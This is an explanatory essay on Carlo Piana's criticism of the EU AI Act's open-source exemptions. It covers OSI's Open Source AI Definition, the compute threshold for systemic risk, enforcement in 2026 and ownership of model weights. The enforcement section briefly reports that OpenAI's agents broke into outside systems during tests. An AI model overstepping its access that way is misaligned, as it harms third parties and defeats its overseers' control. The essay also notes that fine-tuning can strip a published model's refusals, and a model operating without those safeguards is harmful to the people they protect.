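# Carlo Piana on the EU AI Act's treatment of open-source AI models

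## Carlo Piana, the Open Source Initiative and the AI Act

Carlo Piana is a lawyer in Milan who specialises in information technology and free software. From October 2023 to October 2024 he chaired the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the California-based non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. During that time OSI wrote the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which sets out when an artificial intelligence system can be called open source. Meanwhile, the European Union passed the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, its general law on artificial intelligence, with special rules for AI under a free and open-source licence. Piana (2024) wrote that the Act expressly regulates open-source AI systems and models "(badly, alas!)" in *The Open Source AI Definition*, his slides for a law conference in Turin.

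Piana has practised IT law since 1995 and leads a small group of IT lawyers called Array, according to WordCamp Europe's speaker biography, *Carlo Piana*. For more than ten years he was general counsel to the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for people's right to control the software they use. His best-known case dates from that time. He represented the foundation and the Samba Team in the European Commission's decade-long antitrust fight with Microsoft, which Microsoft lost, according to OpenForum Europe's *OFE nominates Carlo Piana to the OSI Board of Directors*. Samba is free software that lets other computers share files with Windows machines, and its developers needed Microsoft to disclose how its network protocols worked.

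Piana joined OSI's board in April 2022. He served as vice secretary until 9 October 2023, when he became chair (Array, 2023). He stepped down as chair on 28 October 2024 but stayed on the board. Open Source Initiative's *Board Member* page lists his current term as ending in March 2028.

### Source code, licences and trained models

A programmer writes source code, text that other programmers can read and change, and a tool then translates it into instructions for the computer. Anyone who receives only the translated version can run the program but can hardly study or alter it. Copyright also forbids most copying and changing without the author's permission. Open-source software removes both obstacles. The author publishes the source code and attaches a licence that grants everyone the freedom to use the program for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it.

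The Open Source Initiative (OSI) judges licences against its Open Source Definition, a list of ten rules from the late 1990s. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a web page about its newer definition, OSI calls the older one "a practical guide to judge if legal documents grant the four freedoms". By Piana's count, nine and a half of the ten rules are about licensing. The remaining half, in rule 2, requires source code to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". This requirement stops developers from publishing deliberately scrambled code and calling it open.

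A trained AI model has no equivalent text. Developers write the training code, which adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, step by step until the model's output fits the data. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* says the behaviour of such systems "emerges from training processes rather than explicit programming". Nobody can tell why the model answers as it does by reading the weights. A developer who wants to change the model can train the existing weights further on new examples, or start again from scratch, which takes the original training code and either the original data or something close to it. The "preferred form" therefore depends on the intended change, and the Open Source Initiative made finding out what rule 2 means for trained models the top objective of its AI work.

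Piana wrote more bluntly in Turin that AI models "do not have 'source'". He allowed that AI systems do, but he put the impact of that at zero, presumably because the ordinary program code around a model does little to determine how it behaves. He warned open-source people, and lawyers above all, of a "rude awakening", since "Licenses are not central any more", and he asked which intellectual property right controls a model's weights.

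### What OSI adopted in October 2024

OSI began discussing AI in 2022. Early in 2023 it suggested a drafting process like the one used for version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used free software licence. The process would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. The partners OSI approached all worried that this was too slow. In Piana's words, "Then hell broke loose", and OSI went public sooner than it had planned.

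The drafters first adapted the four freedoms to AI. Four working groups then examined four existing AI systems and voted on which components a person would need to exercise those freedoms. OSI classified each component by comparing its votes with the mean number of votes per component, μ. Components with more than 2μ votes were required, those with 1.5μ to 2μ likely required, those with 0.5μ to μ likely not required, and those with less than 0.5μ not required. OSI's description gives no label to the band between μ and 1.5μ. The result was a checklist of 17 components to go with the definition. By Piana's account, the process took a year and led to the loss of a board member and some funding, though the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation contributed a quarter of a million dollars.

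The board voted on 27 October 2024 in Raleigh, North Carolina, at its first in-person meeting since the pandemic. According to the minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2024), nine directors attended, Piana moved the resolution, Tracy Hinds seconded it and all the others approved. The meeting lasted a little over an hour. The next day, OSI released version 1.0 at All Things Open, an industry conference, and Piana stepped down as chair.

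The adopted text defines an open-source AI as a system available "under terms and in a way that grant the freedoms" to use it for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works and inspect its components, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. It then makes access to the preferred form for modification a precondition of those freedoms, and for machine-learning systems it says what that form must contain:

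- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This means a complete description of all the data, including data that the developer cannot share: where it came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and how the developer processed and filtered it. It also means a list of all publicly available training data and a list of all data obtainable from third parties, for a fee if need be, each with directions for getting it.
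- **Code.** The developer must publish the complete source code for training and running the system, under a licence that OSI has approved. The code has to show how the developer processed the data and how the training went.
- **Parameters.** The weights and other settings must be available under terms that OSI has approved. The text suggests that saved copies from key intermediate stages of training might be among them.

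The first of these is the contested one, because it requires descriptions and directions where many critics wanted the data itself. In OSI's press release, Ayah Bdeir, who leads AI strategy at Mozilla, welcomed the definition for requiring enough information to let an expert "recreate" a system "using the same or similar data". The adopted text says "build" instead of "recreate" and does not include the phrase about the same or similar data.

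Two further provisions of the definition matter for a comparison with the AI Act. First, the requirements are the same for a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so a developer who publishes weights alone cannot call them "Open Source weights" without also supplying the data information and the code that produced them. Second, the definition does not prescribe a legal mechanism for freeing the parameters. They "may be free by their nature", or they may need a licence or some other legal instrument, and OSI expected the law to become clearer with time. The definition therefore leaves open whether its central component needs a licence at all, which is very different from the ten rules of 1998 and quite close to what Piana wrote about licences a month later.

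### The law he was commenting on

Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for AI systems, meaning working products and services, depend on the level of risk. It bans some practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems. In *The AI Act Explained*, a presentation from the Commission's AI Office, Ulbrich (2024) describes limited-risk systems as permitted but subject to transparency duties such as watermarking and labelling. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The rules for systems and the rules for models both contain exemptions for open-source releases.

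Ciurcina (2024), in *Free and open source exceptions in AI Act*, quotes the Act's definition of an AI system as a "machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OSAID uses the same words, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. But the OSAID applies the same test to models and systems, while the Act gives them different duties and exemptions. Developers who want to know what they gain from openness under EU law must therefore first establish whether they have released a model or a system.

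### The Turin slides

EOLE, the European Open Source & Free Software Law Event, is a conference series that began in 2008. Its 2024 meeting took place in Turin on 29 November, a month after the OSAID came out. EOLE's *Navigating the New EU Regulatory Landscape in Open Source* (2024) lists a two-hour session on the AI Act, with ninety minutes for three speakers followed by a round table. The organisers noted that the Act's exceptions for free and open source sounded like good news, then asked what "free and open source" meant. Marco Ciurcina, another lawyer, was scheduled to discuss the exceptions, Laura Garbati of CSI Piemonte to discuss transparency in public administration, and Piana to discuss OSI's definition. Piana brought up the Act as one reason for having such a definition, which partly explains why he said so little about it.

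Every slide credits the copyright to Carlo Piana and the Open Source Initiative and lists contributions by G.B. Gallus and Alberto Pianon, Piana's colleagues at Array. Piana is the named author and the speaker, so it is fair to treat the opinions as his. However, the slides do not identify who drafted each one, and his colleagues may have contributed to the pages that paraphrase the Act.

Piana presented his reasons for a definition as a play in three acts. In the first, companies were already selling models as "soi-disant" open source, some of them very far from it. OSI looks after the name, which would lose its meaning if anyone could use it. Piana's example was Llama, Meta's family of models, whose licence he criticised for limiting fields of use or business models. Such a licence denies users the freedom to use a system for any purpose, whatever else its developer publishes. Stefano Maffulli,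 OSI's executive director, had made the same complaint in the *Financial Times*, accusing Meta of polluting the term. OSI would have had to defend the name even if the EU had never legislated on AI.

In the second act, Piana argued that open source is a means to "frictionless, permissionless innovation", in which people can build on one another's work without stopping to ask. The four freedoms make that possible. In software, those freedoms depend on available source code and a licence, mainly a copyright licence. He therefore called "open source" a synecdoche, the name of a part that stands for the whole. If he is right, open-source AI is not a contradiction in terms just because a model has no source code. One has to begin from the freedoms and work out what a person needs in order to exercise them, as OSI's working groups did. This argument shows that some new list of components is necessary,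 but not that OSI picked the right ones. A critic who holds that nobody can really study a model without its training data could accept every step and still reject OSI's list.

The third act, the "Gran Finale", is the remark about the AI Act. It doesn't spell out why the law makes a definition necessary, but the reason is easy to infer. Once a law attaches exemptions to the words "free and open-source", developers have money at stake in what those words mean. The company in the first act, which uses a restrictive licence, now has a legal motive for its label as well as a commercial one. Hinds, who succeeded Piana as chair, came closer to saying this. She told Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, that OSI wanted to "drive a stake in the ground" so that policymakers, among others, would "have something to work with". That is her account of OSI's aim, and Piana's slides contain no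 such appeal to lawmakers.

Piana also doesn't explain "badly" in the slides. The several pages after the remark quote or paraphrase the Act's exemptions and its description of a free and open-source licence, without criticism. He then asks who owns what in a model's weights and architecture, and announces that licences are no longer central. This order suggests that he is criticising the EU for basing its exemptions on licences just when licences had stopped settling the matter. That is the most natural reading of the slides, but he may have said something more specific in Turin.

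### A short record

There is little else to check that reading against. The organisers offer the speakers' slides and a short summary of the session but list no recording. EOLE's summary covers Piana's points about source code, the four freedoms and Llama but leaves out his verdict on the Act.

His most formal statement on the definition is in the press release of 28 October 2024, where the Open Source Initiative (2024) quoted him as chair. He called the drafting process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" and said the board was confident that the result met the standards of the Open Source Definition and the four freedoms. He did not mention the AI Act. The statement is hard to reconcile with the slides, in which he went through the Open Source Definition's rules on licensing and source code and concluded that "nothing of this makes sense anymore in AI". The two are compatible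 if "standards" means the freedoms behind the rules. But a chair's press statement is a poor guide to his private opinion. In *A Vision for OSI's Future*, a forum post from his 2025 re-election campaign, Piana argued that directors may disagree among themselves but must support the board's final decisions in public, and that anyone who cannot accept this should step aside. The slides, with their jokes about lost sleep, are probably closer to how he talks when he is not speaking for the board.

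He also gave a brief comment to the technology site The New Stack. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024), an article on the definition's critics, quotes the comment, which is about the room the definition leaves for later change and, again, not about the Act.

Since 2023, Piana's talks on EU law have usually been about the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components. It is the subject of both EU law talks listed in SFSCON's *Carlo Piana*, his speaker page for a free software conference in Bolzano, and the only EU law he named in his 2025 candidate statement, Open Source Initiative's *Carlo Piana*. In that statement, he promised to keep OSI "leading the conversation about AI" and to fight "open washing", the practice of calling restricted products open. A year later, he ran for a seat at the Eclipse Foundation, which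 hosts open-source projects, and wrote in Eclipse Foundation's *Carlo Piana 2026 candidate* about giving open source more weight in public debate. He did not mention the AI Act in either statement.

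## What the Act exempts, and what changes when a model poses systemic risk

Four provisions of the AI Act relieve open-source developers of duties. Article 2(12) covers AI systems, Article 25(4) covers tools and components, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) cover general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, reworded Article 25(4) but kept its exemption, and left the other three provisions unchanged.

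### Systems and components

Article 2(12) has the broadest wording. The Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", according to the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Anyone who releases a system openly is exempt from all the Act's duties on systems, unless the developer offers it for a high-risk use or it falls under Article 5, which lists banned practices, or Article 50, which covers transparency. Article 50 requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and providers of image or text generators to mark their output as artificial.

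Someone who publishes an open-source program for sorting holiday photos has no duties under the Act, but a developer who offers open-source software for ranking job applicants has all the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The law firm Orrick calls the Act's open-source exception "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). That seems right, because much of the open-source AI that people now use generates text or images and so comes under Article 50.

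The 2026 amendments changed the practical effect of this exemption but not its wording. They postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They also added two bans to Article 5, in force since 2 December 2026, which apply even to systems released under an open licence. One covers systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to tools built for those purposes, and also to systems for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

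However, under recital 12 of the amending regulation, a provider who learns of misuse need only take reasonable corrective measures. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as its example. Legislators evidently accepted that a developer who has handed out copies can do less about misuse than a company that offers the system through its own website.

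Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system to sign written agreements with the suppliers of its parts, so that it gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers are exempt if they publish tools or components "other than general-purpose AI models" under an open licence. For instance, the maintainer of an open-source data-cleaning library does not have to sign an agreement with every medical-device maker that uses it. Recital 89 encourages, but does not oblige, such developers to publish model cards and data sheets, which are short descriptions of a model or dataset.

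The amendments added AI models to the list of supplied parts in Article 25(4) and made breaches of that paragraph punishable by fines. The exemption therefore matters more to those who have it, but developers of open general-purpose models don't. Read literally, the paragraph will require them to make a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on their model, including companies they have never heard of. This is odd because Article 53(2) frees many of the same developers from preparing documentation for the same companies.

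### General-purpose models

Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators on matters such as training, testing and energy use, and must give information to companies that want to build on the model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content.

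Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from the two documentation duties. The licence must allow "access, usage, modification, and distribution", and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks."

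The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone because, according to Recital 104, a developer can publish a model under an open licence without revealing much about the training data or how it dealt with copyright. Providers of open models must also cooperate with the authorities. Article 53(2) therefore saves a developer only a limited amount of work. Technical documentation takes effort, but a developer who has published the architecture and instructions for use has already done some of it.

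Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years and answers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Article 54(6) exempts providers of open-source models on the same conditions as Article 53(2), including that the model does not pose systemic risk. This may well be the most useful of the four exemptions for a small group of volunteers in Brazil or India, because professional representatives charge fees.

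### What Piana's slides leave out

Piana covered all four provisions in Turin. His slide on Article 2(12) is accurate and includes the exceptions. He also noted that Article 25(4) leaves out general-purpose models, although he put it under the odd heading "General exclusions for Open Source AI models".

The slide on Articles 53 and 54 is wrong. Piana wrote that the obligations are "not applicable" to providers of open models that meet the publication conditions. This is correct for Article 54's duty to appoint a representative, as long as the model does not pose systemic risk. It is only half correct for Article 53, which still requires a copyright policy and a training summary. A developer who relied on the slide could publish a model without either and break the law.

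The slides do not mention systemic risk. This may be because the programme gave the exceptions to Ciurcina, and Piana may have filled the gaps aloud. Still, the omission affects how to interpret his word "badly". The loss of the exemptions for the most powerful models is an obvious target for an open-source advocate, but he does not criticise it in the slides. If anything, they make the Act look more generous to open models than it is. The rest of this section describes the law's effect, which Piana may or may not object to.

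### The compute threshold

The European Commission describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. One example would be a model making it easier to develop biological weapons. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

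The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, so notification can come before training ends. According to Recital 112, early warning is especially valuable for models planned for open release, since compliance may be harder to secure afterwards. The provider may argue, along with the notification, that its model exceptionally does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands, though a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

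A common rule of thumb gives the compute for training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

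Meta reported the same total. Newer models often divide their parameters into groups and send each token through only some of the groups, so the calculation counts only the parameters each token uses, called active parameters. The table shows this calculation for three models whose weights anyone can download, based on the developers' figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
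|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI, 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | No |

Putting DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters into the formula would wrongly give about 6 × 10^25. The estimates also leave out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. GLM-5 would exceed the threshold if those stages added about 50% to its estimated compute.

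GLM-5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, yet only Llama is above the threshold. Developers have learned to get more from each operation, so a fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to capability every year. The Commission can correct for this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on criteria that include benchmark results and the number of registered business users. The number of registered users is a poor measure for open models, because people who download weights do not have to register with the developer.

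Meta does not yet have to comply with the Act for Llama 3.1. According to the European Commission, the Act applies from 2 August 2027 to general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025. The 2027 date also applies to DeepSeek-V3, but not to GLM-5. From then on, Meta's duties under Articles 53 to 55 will not depend on whether Llama's licence is really open source, unless Meta first persuades the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

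### Controlling a model that anyone can copy

When an open-source model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider loses the exemptions from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The provider also takes on the duties in Article 55, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) sets out in a one-page chart. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the equipment it runs on against intruders.

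A company that keeps its weights private can do much of this after launch. It can look for misuse in its logs, close accounts, add filters and, if necessary, switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights can do these things only for copies it runs itself, and everyone else's copies run without its knowledge. In a joint report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy but that much of the use is "hard to track". A developer that cannot see who is using its model will probably hear about serious incidents from journalists or victims, if at all.

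A further difficulty is that a user with modest hardware can train a published model on new examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of this, so the person who does it takes on none of the Article 55 duties. The original developer has to anticipate such changes before release, when it can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish.

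Cybersecurity is the one duty that becomes lighter when a model's weights are published, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download. The Commission's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, therefore ends its security commitments for a model once its weights are public.

The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as a measure to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. None of this is realistic once thousands of people have saved the weights. The provider could delete the download page and shut down its own service, and the Commission could press European hosting sites to remove their copies, but the model would remain in circulation.

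The difficulty of meeting certain duties does not justify exempting open models from them, because an open licence does not reduce what a model can do. A model that could help someone attack a power grid could do so under any licence, and the developer of an open model has no way to cut that person off. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104* gives the legislators' position that openness is not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" once a model poses systemic risk. Nobody can undo the release of an open model, which is a strong reason to test it beforehand.

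Hobbyists' models also fall below the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs around $14 million, and organisations with that much money can afford to test their models.

The better objection is that Article 55 imposes the same duties on a company that controls its model and one that has released it openly, without the allowance that recital 12 now makes for open image generators. If the Commission expected both to monitor and correct their models after release, it could effectively prohibit open release of the most capable models, though no legislator voted for that. But if it judged open developers mainly on what they did before release, the duties would be demanding but possible to meet. The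 outcome depends on enforcement, and there has been little so far.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The 2026 amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

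The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that more than thirty providers received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It adds that the Commission did not publish the full list, so there is no public confirmation that any provider of open models received one. A request for information does not establish that a provider broke the law.

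Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier raised stronger measures on 11 September, after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during tests in the summer. He told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He was answering a question about OpenAI, which can switch off its main models, so his remark is little guide to what the Commission would do with an open one.

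It may also lack the staff to do much. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The July amendments entitle the AI Office to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure.

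There is little evidence on whether open developers meet their remaining duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that one set of the requests dealt with copyright and transparency and was aimed especially at providers that had neither joined voluntary talks with the AI Office nor published training summaries. If that is right, some providers have not met the duty that is easiest to check, but the article does not identify them or separate open models from closed ones. Compliance is possible, since the Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open model from September 2025, published an EU training summary along with the weights.

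## Why the meaning of "open source" in the Act is uncertain

Article 3 of the AI Act defines dozens of terms, but not "free and open-source licence", the phrase on which all four exemptions depend. The closest thing to a definition is in Recital 102, which refers to licences that let people openly share software, data and models, and "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" them with or without changes. A licence still counts if it requires users to credit the original provider and pass the material on under the same or comparable terms.

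Piana quoted these passages in Turin under the heading "[A] Definition", so he cannot have meant that the Act lacks any description of the term. Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024), a page on a European Commission portal, goes further and lists the term as "defined in recital 102". The Act does describe the term, but it contains no precise and binding definition.

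The difference matters because recitals only help to interpret a law. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. A developer might release a model under a licence that allows every use except military use. Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows "usage", and the developer can argue that this one does. A regulator can reply that "freely" in Recital 102 means for any purpose, and no article settles which of them is right.

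Recital 103 is a bigger problem because it adds a condition that none of the four exemptions contains. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, components that developers sell or otherwise monetise, including through technical support, "should not benefit" from the exemptions, except in transactions between microenterprises. A company that publishes a model under an ordinary open licence and sells support for it could still meet every condition in Article 53(2). It could reasonably argue that a recital cannot remove an exemption that the article grants.

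At about the same time, EU legislators wrote a binding definition of an open-source licence into the Interoperable Europe Act, which concerns digital public services. Article 2(12) of that Act defines it as a licence that permits reuse, redistribution and modification of software "for all uses". Copying that wording into the AI Act would have settled the military example. But the same definition requires source code and a declaration by "the right holder", and a set of weights has no source code and perhaps no right holder.

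### How the phrase entered the Act

The exemption first appeared in the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, according to *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026), a peer-reviewed legal analysis. Parliament wanted to exempt "AI components provided under free and open-source licences", except for risky uses and foundation models, its term at the time for what became general-purpose models. Open-source groups asked lawmakers to improve this text. The first request in EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AI Act* was to "define AI components clearly".

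In September 2023, Meta proposed deleting the exclusion of foundation models and extending the exemption to "similarly permissive licences". The final Act gives open general-purpose models a partial exemption but omits Meta's wording on licences. This is some evidence that a licence must be open source, not merely close to it, although an unadopted lobbying proposal is a weak guide to what legislators intended.

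The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 contained almost the final wording of Article 2(12), but one recital still spelled "open source" both with and without a hyphen. Kazeeva suggests that nobody defined the term, which may be because the exemption was added late. Haste can only be part of the reason, since the undefined phrase had by then been in Parliament's text for six months. Legislators may have assumed that everyone knew what an open-source licence was, which was more or less true for software.

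### Who owns the weights?

Better drafting would not resolve Piana's deeper objection, that licences have lost their central place. He did not apply this objection, or his question about rights in weights and architecture, to the Act, but both bear on its exemptions. The exemptions depend on a licence, which permits something the right holder could otherwise forbid. If nobody holds a right in the weights, there is nothing for the licence to permit.

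The architecture half of Piana's question is easier to answer. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) that copyright does not protect an abstract architecture, though it can protect the code that expresses it. A patent may cover an architecture that forms part of a technical invention. If no patent applies, anyone can build on a published architecture, and an ordinary software licence works for the code.

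The firm calls copyright in weights "doubtful". EU copyright requires an author's free and creative choices, and weights ordinarily come from automated optimisation. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the point. Sousa e Silva, in Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, adds that weights are functional, and that EU law denies originality where technical function dictates the form of expression. He considers the objection that compiled software is also just numbers and still has copyright, but a compiled program, unlike weights, translates something a programmer wrote. Henderson and Lemley (2024) likewise conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that weights are largely not copyrightable under American law.

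Sousa e Silva prefers the EU database right, which protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. He argues that weights are a collection of separate values that anyone can look up in a file. However, the Court of Justice does not count money spent on creating the contents towards that investment, and training appears to create the weights. He answers that training reorganises information already present in the data. This argument is ingenious but strained, because a database must consist of items that keep their value when separated, and a single weight is useless without the rest of the network. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), a law firm's guide, rejects the database right for trained models. Quintais' *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) treats whether the right applies as a key open question.

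Even if Sousa e Silva is right, only people and companies based in the EU can hold the database right, so Meta, DeepSeek and the Swiss universities behind Apertus could not claim it. Trade secrecy can protect weights that a company keeps secret, but this protection generally ends on publication, so it doesn't help with open models.

Other people may have rights in the weights even if the developer has none. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were reproductions of those lyrics. The law firm Hannes Snellman points out that a British court reached a very different conclusion that month in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. If the Munich court is right, a developer could release a model under a fully open licence and still be unable to give permission on the songwriters' behalf.

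Developers can try to impose terms by contract instead, but a contract binds only those who agree to it, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may not have agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that no model developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms. If no one owns the weights, Llama's restrictions may bind hardly anyone, yet they can still disqualify Meta from an exemption under the Act.

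### A model published without a licence

Suppose a laboratory in Lyon trains a general-purpose model well below the systemic-risk threshold. It publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, but no licence, because its lawyers believe nobody can own weights. If they are right, everyone is already free to use, change and share the model.

But the exemption in Article 53(2) applies to models "released under a free and open-source licence", and this one has no licence. On a literal reading, the laboratory must prepare the technical documentation. A second laboratory that published identical weights under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, would be exempt, even though the Lyon lawyers would say that its licence had no effect on the weights.

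The Lyon laboratory could argue that its model serves the purpose of the exemption. Recital 102 justifies special treatment by open models' transparency and benefits for research, and the laboratory's model offers both. But users cannot safely rely on silence. If the lawyers are wrong, the laboratory could still have a right it never gave up, and could assert it after companies had built products on the model. Requiring written permission protects those companies.

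The laboratory can solve its problem with one sentence granting everyone whatever rights it may have, because a licence can work as a promise not to sue even when nobody knows whether there is anything to sue over. Piana's objection is therefore less serious for the exemption than it first seems. It matters more for licence conditions, such as crediting the developer or sharing modified versions on the same terms. If there is no underlying right, someone who received the weights from a third party could probably ignore both conditions.

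Most developers of popular models choose a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0. But according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, an audit by Jewitt and colleagues in February 2026 found that 95.8% of supposedly permissive models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lacked the licence text.

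*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) suggests that some publishers on Hugging Face wrongly believe they qualify for the exemption. It cites earlier research finding that fewer than half of the models there had a model card, where publishers usually put the usage information that Article 53(2) requires. Many of those models are probably too small to be covered anyway, since the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training used more than 10^23 operations.

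### The Commission's answer

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle many of the practical questions. They treat a licence as a grant of permissions under specified terms, which would probably cover the one-sentence grant from Lyon. But they also describe free and open-source licensing as licensing that "makes use of copyright". The Commission therefore assumes that the right Piana questioned exists, and it cannot create that right by issuing guidelines.

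A licence must give users all four rights that Article 53(2) lists. The table shows how the Commission applies this requirement and how it tests for monetisation.

| Subject | Disqualifies the model | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Research-only or non-commercial terms; a separate licence above a certain number of users | Crediting the developer; keeping the same terms for modified versions |
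| Access | Payment; unfair discrimination, for example by country of origin | Reasonable security checks on users |
| Distribution | A ban on passing on the model or its components | Keeping copyright notices |
| Services | Support that users must buy to get access | Optional support; a paid premium version alongside the free one |
| Hosting | Availability only on the provider's own site, with fees or advertising | Free download without any obligation to buy |
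| Personal data | Collection as a condition of access, for commercial gain | Processing strictly limited to the model's security |

The rule on user numbers applies to Llama 3.1 because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. On this point, the Commission agrees with Piana's criticism of Llama.

The Commission's guidelines are more lenient about monetisation than Recital 103. The recital excludes components monetised through technical support, without distinguishing between compulsory and optional support. Under the guidelines, a company can give its model away and sell optional support, which is how many open-source software companies earn their money. That result is sensible, but it depends on a generous reading of the recital.

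The guidelines are least precise on safety. A licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but it may contain "specific, safety-oriented terms" restricting uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on developing biological weapons would surely be acceptable. A ban on all military use might not be, since it would also cover harmless uses such as translating a field kitchen's menus.

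*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the licence for BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation. A developer with a similar licence would have to guess whether the Commission considered each ban proportionate.

The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and a provider that clearly meets the tests faces little risk of enforcement by the AI Office. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider fined by the Commission could ask the EU courts to rule that the monetisation test has no basis in the Act's articles. The courts could also find the Commission too lenient and hold that "freely" does not allow any safety restrictions.

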